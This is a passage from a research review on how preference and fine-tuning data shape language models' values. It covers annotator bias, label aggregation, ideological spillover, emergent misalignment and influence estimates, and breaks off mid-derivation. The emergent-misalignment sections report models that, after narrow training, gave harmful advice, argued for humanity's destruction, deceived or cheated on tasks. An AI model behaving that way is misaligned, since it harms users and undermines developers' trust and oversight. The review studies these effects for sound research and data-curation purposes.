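In the experiment, a small, identifiable part of the data had a large effect on the reward model's judgement of safety. But the new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and nobody trained a chatbot with it. Swapping the labels also replaced the voters' choices with the researchers' judgement. That may be right for requests involving abuse, but the dataset no longer records what LMArena's visitors preferred.

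The same change affects the rankings of finished models. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's Elo ratings with the swapped labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Counting topics instead of preferences

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit, used a list of seven human values drawn from philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers assigned one value to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, then trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on three complete datasets. In a check of 500 results, people agreed with the classifier 84% of the time.

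| Value | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour practical information over social and civic values. But in HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected responses have almost the same mix of values, so the results are almost no evidence of what annotators liked. The classifier's input combined the user's prompt with the response and was limited to 128 tokens. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical until the final reply, so in long conversations the part that differed may have been cut off. For WebGPT, the researchers analysed only the first answer in each pair, whether or not annotators had preferred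 it.

The audit is better understood as a survey of the conversations' topics. That is still useful, because a model can't learn much about how people want it to discuss justice from data that rarely mentions it. The hand-labelling also turned up preferred responses that few developers would want to teach a model. In one, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant complies by proposing to redefine the word "woman".

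### Who the annotators were

Anthropic hired US workers for HH-RLHF through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork, and largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues reviewed these workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and raised varied subjects, but didn't select them for their judgement of responses. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

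Of the 115 general workers in the published demographic table, 94 were white, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Hispanic. Almost two-thirds had a degree, and only two were 65 or older. The table doesn't cover politics or religion, which might matter more for many questions of value. This small group has had a wide influence through HH-RLHF. By 2024, according to Obi and colleagues, people had downloaded the dataset more than 109,000 times and used it to train over 156 models.

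Two later projects recruited more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the research platform Prolific to find 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and set quotas for 33 other countries. Participants filled in a survey about their background and values, and many of their conversations dealt with personal values or controversial subjects. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

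Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Community Alignment, the largest of the three datasets.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they came from | US | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
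| Source of responses | Anthropic's own models | 21 different models | One model, told to vary the values |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Pay per hour | Varied | £9 | $28–90 |

### Diverse annotators, similar answers

Recruiting a wider range of people has little effect if the responses they compare don't give them anything to disagree about. The earlier measurements of HH-RLHF's value gap showed that the two responses in most pairs take nearly the same stance on political topics. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limitation in PRISM, even though its responses came from 21 models.

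They first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, with four responses to each. Two responses took opposite sides of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The researchers focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise physical and economic security, to self-expression.

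In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle of both dimensions. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive. The models' range included only 41% of the people. This figure may exaggerate the mismatch somewhat, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary answer.

Developers usually sample candidate responses independently. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four sampled this way contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. When they instead asked a single model to write all four together and "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named no particular value.

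They then tested whether this variety affects what a model can learn. They used PRISM's prompts and had a model judge label each set of responses according to one target value, such as traditional values. Fine-tuning on the labels barely moved the models towards the target when the responses were sampled independently, whether from one model or 21. With the deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so these win rates may be too high, but it also did both for the models that barely moved.

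This helps to explain a difference that Movva and colleagues noticed between PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. Responses in PRISM differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question at all, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or a low budget. But telling a model to represent diverse values probably also produced answers like the environmental advice about formal wear, which force a value into a question that didn't call for it.

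### Do annotators' backgrounds affect a model's opinions?

There is good evidence that people from different groups make different choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that annotators' reactions to sustainability and to spiritual reflections varied significantly with their politics, while their reactions to traditional, authority-respecting advice varied with their country. However, the published results give only the statistical significance of these differences, not their direction or size, and in such a large dataset a small difference can be highly significant.

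Kirk and colleagues also simulated the effect of letting different groups choose a model. They drew 100 people at random from their US sample and found the model that those people rated highest. They then calculated its average rating across the whole sample, and separately among people who were not male, not white or under 45. They repeated this many times, then did the same with 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

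When only men chose the model, it generally suited the whole sample less well than one chosen by a representative group. When only white people chose, average ratings across the whole sample appeared slightly better, but non-white participants gave worse ratings, which the overall average would not show. Even the most popular model was the favourite in just 45% of the conversations where it appeared, against up to three others.

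This simulation selects among finished models, which differ in ability, answer length and tone as well as opinions, so it doesn't show that training on men's labels gives a model men's opinions. Zhang and colleagues did train models and showed that consistent labels can move a model towards particular values, but those labels came from a model judge.

The results make it likely that annotators' backgrounds influence a model's opinions when the candidate responses differ in values, but they don't show how large the influence is. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same response pairs, each copy with labels from a different group, and compare the copies' opinions. Community Alignment's prompts with ten or more annotators could provide some of the data. Two random groups of the same size would serve as a control, because any two sets of labels will produce slightly different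 models.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

The discussion so far depends on annotators having a preference and the label recording it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often not the case. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Many people in that study gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because some had no opinion but answered anyway.

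Some people in PRISM rated an identical exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the content gave no basis for a stable preference, and another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced at one time and evasive at another.

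Some of this variation may be reasonable. PRISM's participants rated each reply next to others, using a slider that showed no number, so the same greeting could deserve a higher rating beside a bad reply than beside a good one.

PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. Most ratings were more consistent than that, with 71% of the paired ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings within 15 points of each other.

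The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness and so won't average out as random noise would.

Strict raters may instead look more reliable only because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the other raters could then remove a more lenient point of view along with the noise. Comparing annotators who are equally strict but differ in consistency would help separate leniency from noise. The researchers also leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

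It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary preference data. PluriHarms asks people to rate prompts, whereas most preference datasets ask them to choose between responses, which is often easier. HH-RLHF also excluded choices that workers marked as the weakest preferences, which should have removed some near-arbitrary labels. Recruiting different people is unlikely to fix the inconsistency, because demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of it.

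Even people with a clear, stable goal can give different labels depending on how a developer asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants a simple delivery game in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then compared short sections of two routes.

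Suppose both sections take three moves. The first collects two coins but ends six moves from the destination, and the second collects none but ends one move away. The first has the higher score so far, −1 against −3, but the second can still lead to a higher final total, at most 46 against 43. Both are sensible ways to compare the sections, and the rules of the game don't determine which one an annotator should use.

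Showing participants one of these measures on the screen, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices towards it. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in only some settings. Training people to judge by points so far carried over to a different game, but training them to judge by the best possible outcome did not, perhaps because it was tiring.

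Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied routes on a grid, and they expect their methods to matter most for tasks with many steps. Their experiment shows that two groups with the same goal can produce different labels because of the interface or the training they received, so a difference between datasets is not necessarily a difference between people. It doesn't show how much an interface changes people's views on a topic such as abortion.

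### How pooling labels erases a minority

Even when annotators have real and stable preferences, combining their labels can hide some of those preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss," with one response offering comfort through faith and the other offering secular comfort. If 70 out of 100 annotators prefer the secular response, combining the labels can hide the preference of the 30 who chose the religious one.

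If the developer takes a majority vote, the label is "secular". With 1,000 similar prompts and the same split, the dataset contains 1,000 labels for secular comfort and none for religious comfort. It would be identical if all 100 annotators had preferred secular comfort every time.

Keeping every individual label preserves the split in the data, but not necessarily in the model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70–30 split corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The secular response gets the higher score for every user, including the 30% who would rather have the other one. With DPO, the loss is lowest when

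$$\beta \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{secular})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{secular})} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{religious})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{religious})}\right) = \ln\frac{70}{30}$$

If the model was equally likely to give either response before training, the final odds are $(70/30)^{1/\beta}$ to 1:

| $\beta$ | Odds of secular to religious | Share of secular responses |
|---|---|---|
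| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

Only the first row reproduces the annotators' split, and developers often choose values closer to the one in the last row. Real training usually stops before reaching this point, so the minority response may not disappear so completely. But a model that already leaned secular, as the 21 models in the survey did, would start closer to that outcome.

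Some minority preferences are easier to accommodate than others. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer prose to lists, although a response loses 48 points overall for using prose. They used up to 16 conversations per person to learn individual preferences on this feature, which improved the AUC of their predictions by up to about 1%. They did not personalize political features, because a model that adapts to each user's politics could trap people in an echo chamber. A developer can give each person the formatting they like, but on a contested moral question someone has to decide whether the model should follow the majority, adapt to the user or present both views.

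A developer also has to know that the minority exists. If 30% of people hold a preference, a dataset with one annotator per prompt, such as HH-RLHF or PRISM, has a 70% chance of missing it on a given prompt. With ten annotators per prompt, the chance falls to $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

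## How far do values spread beyond the topics in the data?

Researchers have trained models on one narrow subject and found that the models' answers also changed on subjects the data never mentioned. A developer who tests a model only on the subjects covered by the dataset's prompts can therefore miss much of the data's effect.

### Economics answers and views on crime

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether ordinary, defensible data could shift a model's values on topics the data doesn't cover. They had Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 economics questions from a free-market viewpoint, from a left-leaning viewpoint and in a balanced way. The answers were in dry academic prose and named no parties or politicians. The researchers checked that the answers were factually defensible and stayed on the subject, and all of them passed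 OpenAI's moderation screening. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

They did the same with smaller datasets. One had 100 answers about music that favoured either country or a mix of pop, indie and hip-hop. Another had 62 answers to practical business and finance questions, and a third had 50 answers about workplace policy that tended to explain individual complaints in structural terms. A company might use data like the last two to adapt a model to its work without intending to change the model's politics.

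Graham and colleagues call the result ideological generalisation, and they measure its breadth and its amplification. For breadth, a model judge places each answer on a scale from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The shift in category $k$ is the average change across that category's prompts $P_k$:

$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{p \in P_k}\big(\bar s(p, m_{\text{tuned}}) - \bar s(p, m_{\text{original}})\big)$$

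Here $\bar s(p, m)$ is the average score of model $m$'s answers to prompt $p$. Breadth is the range of categories in which the shift is significantly different from zero. These are some of the results for the economics data, where negative numbers mean a move to the right:

| Category | Free-market data | Balanced data | Left-leaning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
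| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Relationships | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| **Average of ten ideological categories** | **−0.20** | **−0.05** | **+0.20** |

The music data had a similar effect. Averaged over the same ten categories, the answers favouring country music moved the model by −0.22, and those favouring pop, indie and hip-hop moved it by +0.15. The workplace answers produced about 90% of the shift that the left-leaning economics answers did, with a quarter as many examples. All these models scored within one percentage point of the original model on school maths problems, so a developer who tested only ability would have missed the change in values.

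GPT-4.1 was both the model under study and the judge, but GPT-4o and judge models from Anthropic and Google found closely matching shifts. A test without a judge also gave consistent results. When GPT-4.1 had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, it picked the left-coded one 70% of the time before fine-tuning, 42% after fine-tuning on the free-market data and 86% after fine-tuning on the left-leaning data.

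When asked leading questions, some of the models also gave extreme answers, including defences of racist pseudoscience and political violence. Graham and colleagues scored answers to 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, from 0 for no extreme content to 1 for full endorsement. In their appendix, the original model scored 0.14, the free-market model 0.40 and the country-music model 0.64, though the main text gives 0.09 and 0.28 for the first two. The balanced model scored 0.29, which suggests that part of the rise came from a change in manner. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that is neutral or declines without explanation gets a middling score, so a model that merely argues back less will look more extreme.

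### Showing the model examples without training it

A model might already associate free-market economics with conservative views on crime. In that case, a few examples in the prompt could bring out the same views. Graham and colleagues therefore gave the original GPT-4.1 five randomly chosen training examples and asked it to answer in the same way, a technique called few-shot prompting. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the model:

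$$\text{amplification}_k = \bar\Delta_k^{\text{tuned}} - \bar\Delta_k^{\text{prompted}}$$

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, the result depended strongly on whether the examples were left-leaning or free-market. Averaged over the ten categories, the left-leaning examples moved the prompted model by 0.15, about three-quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. The free-market examples moved it by only 0.01, compared with 0.20 from fine-tuning.

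Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. Their figures support this better for the left-leaning data than for the free-market data. On criminal justice, the free-market examples moved the prompted model 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning on the same dataset moved it 0.31 to the right. GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, and five examples may be too few to overcome that. Fine-tuning used each of 200 examples four times, so amplification measures the amount of data as well as the effect of training.

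### Balanced answers, another model and diluted data

The balanced dataset was meant as a control, but it moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten categories. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire scored from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the model went from −8.4 to −3.5. The free-market data moved it slightly less, to −4.0. An even-handed answer is to the right of what a left-leaning model would write, so training on such answers moves the model towards the centre. The fairest estimate of the free-market slant's effect is therefore the difference between the free-market model and the balanced model, which is 0.15 on the main measure rather than 0.20.

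In the replication on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights, the left-leaning economics data moved the model by +0.09 and the free-market data moved it by −0.04. Graham and colleagues describe these effects as smaller but consistent. But the balanced data moved Gemma by −0.06, and scientifically accurate answers about food safety moved it by −0.03, so there is no sign on this measure that the free-market slant itself had an effect. The forced-choice test gives more evidence of an effect, since Gemma picked the left-coded answer 39% of the time before training, 32% after the balanced data and 21% after the free-market data.

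Graham and colleagues also diluted the data by mixing the 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks, then trained GPT-4.1 again. The leftward shift fell by half, to +0.10, and remained significant in every category. The rightward shift nearly disappeared, shrinking to −0.02, with significant changes in only two categories. Adding generic data therefore reduces the shift, but the size of the reduction depends on which way the original model already leans.

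### When only the tone changes

The food-safety data separates what an answer claims from how it sounds. One version gave scientifically accurate answers. Another made the same claims in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. A third gave pseudoscientific answers, which were false, so they don't fit the description of defensible data.

A judge scored the models from 0 for a rigorous, evidence-based style to 1 for a credulous one. Fine-tuning on the accurate answers in a wellness voice raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.48 on health, 0.24 on science and 0.44 on religion. The score also rose by 0.27 on questions about hobbies and games, where there is little to be credulous about, so the judge was probably reacting in part to the wellness vocabulary.

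A separate test is harder to explain that way. Users described dangerous delusions, such as reasons to stop taking medicine, and the judge scored how firmly the model disagreed. Training on sympathetic answers that contained no false claims lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.58, so the sympathetic manner apparently carried over to situations that call for a correction. Training on the false answers lowered it to 0.10 and also lowered the model's score on maths problems by 16 percentage points.

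### Emergent misalignment

All these datasets lean in some direction, but only one of them is wrong, whereas much of the earlier research on this kind of spread used plainly bad data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that could injure someone and arguments for humanity's destruction. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

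The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an explanation that it was for educational purposes. The same flawed code helps a security teacher who asks for it but harms an unsuspecting programmer. This matters to anyone who curates data, because a filter that checked only the code would treat both cases alike.

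*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to bad advice. The OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any area made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

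Safety training made little difference in these experiments, since a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one. The proportion of bad examples mattered more. In datasets of a fixed size, some misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed different bad examples, retrained, and found that some contributed more than others.

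How much a model changes also depends on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the same domain as the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b^{\text{after}} - r_b^{\text{before}}}{1 - r_b^{\text{before}}}$$

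A model that deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards scores 0.2, because its rate rose by 0.1 out of a possible 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Matched models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero.

Both ends of that range need some caution. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training method applied to only part of it. Each combination of model and dataset had just one training run.

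The benchmark also revealed problems with the usual test, which consists of eight open questions. When trained on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on this test but still became noticeably more discriminatory. Models with the same score on it often differed in what they did wrong, most of all in how much they deceived.

### A character the model already represents

Fine-tuning on flawed code can lead a model to give violent advice. The leading explanation is that a base model learns to imitate the many kinds of speaker in its training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers can then strengthen a character who would give such answers. This makes the fine-tuning data more likely, as training is meant to do, but it also makes the model more likely to say other things that character would say.

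Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad data, then pushed the model's internal state along each one to see the effect. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in text where morally dubious characters are speaking. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and pushing the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. The feature separated the misaligned models from the others in every domain they tested. It also became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, a level at which the ordinary test detected no harm, so features like this might help developers screen data.

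Results from reinforcement learning fit the same explanation. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, they took this as a hint that the training drew on something already present in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

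Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such characters. They found similar features in four open models, searched a million web documents for text related to them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

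There is good evidence that these features can cause misalignment, but a single villainous character doesn't fully explain it. Several of the ten strongest features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm. Different datasets activated different mixtures of the ten, and no model's pattern of bad behaviour matched any one feature. Models trained on insecure code tended to talk about control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful recommendations.

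### Why training finds the broad solution

The character explanation doesn't account for why a model changes broadly when it could fit the training data by giving bad medical advice and behaving normally otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, argue that the broad change is easier to learn.

To compare the two solutions, the researchers first had to create the narrow one. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier post on the same work, describes how difficult this was. Ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They then added good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When there was enough good advice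 to remove the general misalignment, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{bad medical advice}) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{tuned}, \text{original};\ \text{other subjects})$$

The second term measures how much the fine-tuned model's predictions on other subjects differ from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

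The broad solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one, needed a smaller change to the weights and was less affected by random noise. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training a narrow model on the same medical data, it became broadly misaligned.

It is odd that the broad solution should do better even on the medical data. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to recognise when a question is medical, and that the loss punishes occasional failures severely. Suppose a broad model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5. A narrow model gives 0.6 when it recognises the subject, which is 95% of the time, and 0.001 when it does not:

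$$\text{broad: } -\ln 0.5 = 0.69 \qquad \text{narrow: } -0.95\ln 0.6 - 0.05\ln 0.001 = 0.83$$

The narrow model gives the bad answers a higher probability on average but has the worse loss. These numbers are invented. A reader of the post objected that a language model should easily recognise a medical question. Nobody has yet shown that such failures occur.

Minegishi and colleagues offer another explanation, based on feature superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Strengthening one concept therefore also strengthens others with nearby directions. If the direction for bad medical advice overlaps with those for other kinds of harm, training on bad medical advice will strengthen those too. This could be the mechanism behind a "character", so it may be compatible with the persona explanation.

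### How much depends on the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to explanations that rely on characters. They took 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each was from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the closest prompts. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well the method works, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts and used whichever layer gave the best result. Even so, in separate experiments, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also partly predicted a model's answers from its activations before fine-tuning.

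The format of the data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Changing the format cut misalignment by about half on average.

They also tested whether one internal direction accounts for misalignment in general, as Soligo and colleagues had found for several advice datasets. Removing a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model instead raised the medical-advice model's rate to 15.3%. At least for that model, the two datasets seem to have caused different internal changes.

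Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Distance from the training data predicted harm in the fine-tuned models but, on average, not in the instructed ones. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from taking on an evil persona. For OLMo 3.1, however, the correlation between distance and harm was −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 with the instruction.

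The persona explanation could also fit most of these results, since a character might appear more strongly when a prompt resembles the text it was learned from. Domingues and colleagues point out that it is impossible to say which explanation is best, because researchers have tested each with different models, data and code. Whichever is right, the finding about distance suggests that curators could start by checking subjects close to those in the data.

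### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also pick up a preference from data in which even a careful reader would see no slant or error, unlike the data in the experiments so far. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a "teacher" model, for example, to love cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

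Researchers usually study the effect with a teacher and student that start from the same model, and they do not expect it to occur reliably between unrelated models. This is partly why Graham and colleagues had Claude write the data for GPT-4.1. A developer who trains a model on its own earlier outputs, or on those of a closely related model, lacks this protection.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found more conditions. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune cheaply. It leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to them:

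$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

In LoRA, the rank $r$ sets how complex the addition to the weights can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks, and that the best rank depended on the animal. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

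The transfer of the teacher's preference to the student also depended on a familiar context. Qwen2.5-7B normally receives a short opening instruction that states the model's name. When this instruction was present in both training and testing, a student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When the instruction was left out at testing, the figure was about 13%.

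Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning fragile, which seems right for the open models they tested. They found none in Llama 3.1. But the effect occurs reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public, and many developers use LoRA with the same opening instruction throughout. Most of the experiments concern a liking for some animal, so they give little evidence about whether a stance on immigration would pass as easily.

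### Harmless facts that imply an identity

Betley and colleagues later found that training on true or once-accepted facts can shift a model's whole identity. Paulo and colleagues describe models that were trained on facts from a particular century and then reasoned as if they lived in it, even in unrelated conversations. Outdated names for birds can have a similar effect. Each example is innocuous, but together they fit a speaker from another time better than a modern assistant. The effect depends on this pattern, so a few old bird names among thousands of modern ones would change a model much less.

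Models also became misaligned when other researchers trained them on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues found that the internal direction for this misalignment was very similar to the one produced by training on bad medical advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. Rewriting the same preferences as computer code removed the similarity.

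A reviewer who approves examples one at a time would pass all of this data. Asking what kind of person would have written the whole dataset might catch the old bird names, but it wouldn't help with lists of numbers. Few-shot prompting is another possible check, but it is unreliable. When Graham and colleagues prompted a model with examples of the original insecure code, it behaved almost normally, even though fine-tuning on that code produces misalignment.

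### Is narrow data a fair test?

Minder and colleagues argue that this kind of experiment is a poor proxy for full-scale training, because it trains a model on a single subject rather than many at once. Results from mixing in other data partly support them. Adding generic examples nearly removed one of the two shifts in the economics experiment, and GPT-4o became misaligned only when bad code made up most of the dataset. Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with fewer than 150 examples of secure code, so later training may often undo the damage before anyone uses the model.

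Diluting the harmful data is less reassuring when that data is bad medical advice, which caused emergent misalignment when it made up a sixth of the dataset. Emergent misalignment has also appeared outside artificial datasets. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who observed it in production reinforcement learning after a model learned to cheat on its tasks.

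The criticism also applies mainly to companies that train models from scratch. Many of their customers fine-tune a finished model on a small set of examples about one subject, with no other data mixed in and no training afterwards, so the narrow experiment is close to what they do.

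## How do influence estimates trace a behaviour to training examples?

Most of the experiments described so far compared models trained on different datasets. A developer who finds an unwanted value in a finished model instead needs to find the examples responsible for it within one mixed dataset. An influence estimate scores how much one training example contributed to a given behaviour.

### Retraining without one example

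The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the behaviour changes. To do this for every example in Alpaca, a developer would have to fine-tune 52,002 models. If each run took an hour, the experiment would take almost six years on one machine.

One training run per example might not be enough. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the measured effect of removing one example is very sensitive to this randomness. A developer would have to repeat each run and average the results.

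Removing examples one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, addresses this by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the other data. As Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a paper on a software library for influence estimates, this takes $2^n$ training runs for a dataset of $n$ examples, so twenty examples would need more than a million runs.

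Even a limited check by retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for such a check, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

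The main idea is to treat removal as one end of a sliding scale. In a dataset of $N$ examples, each one normally counts for $1/N$ of the average loss. Suppose example $z$ counts for an extra amount $\epsilon$. The best weights for the model are then

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \right], \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta)$$

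Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$ removes the example. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction:

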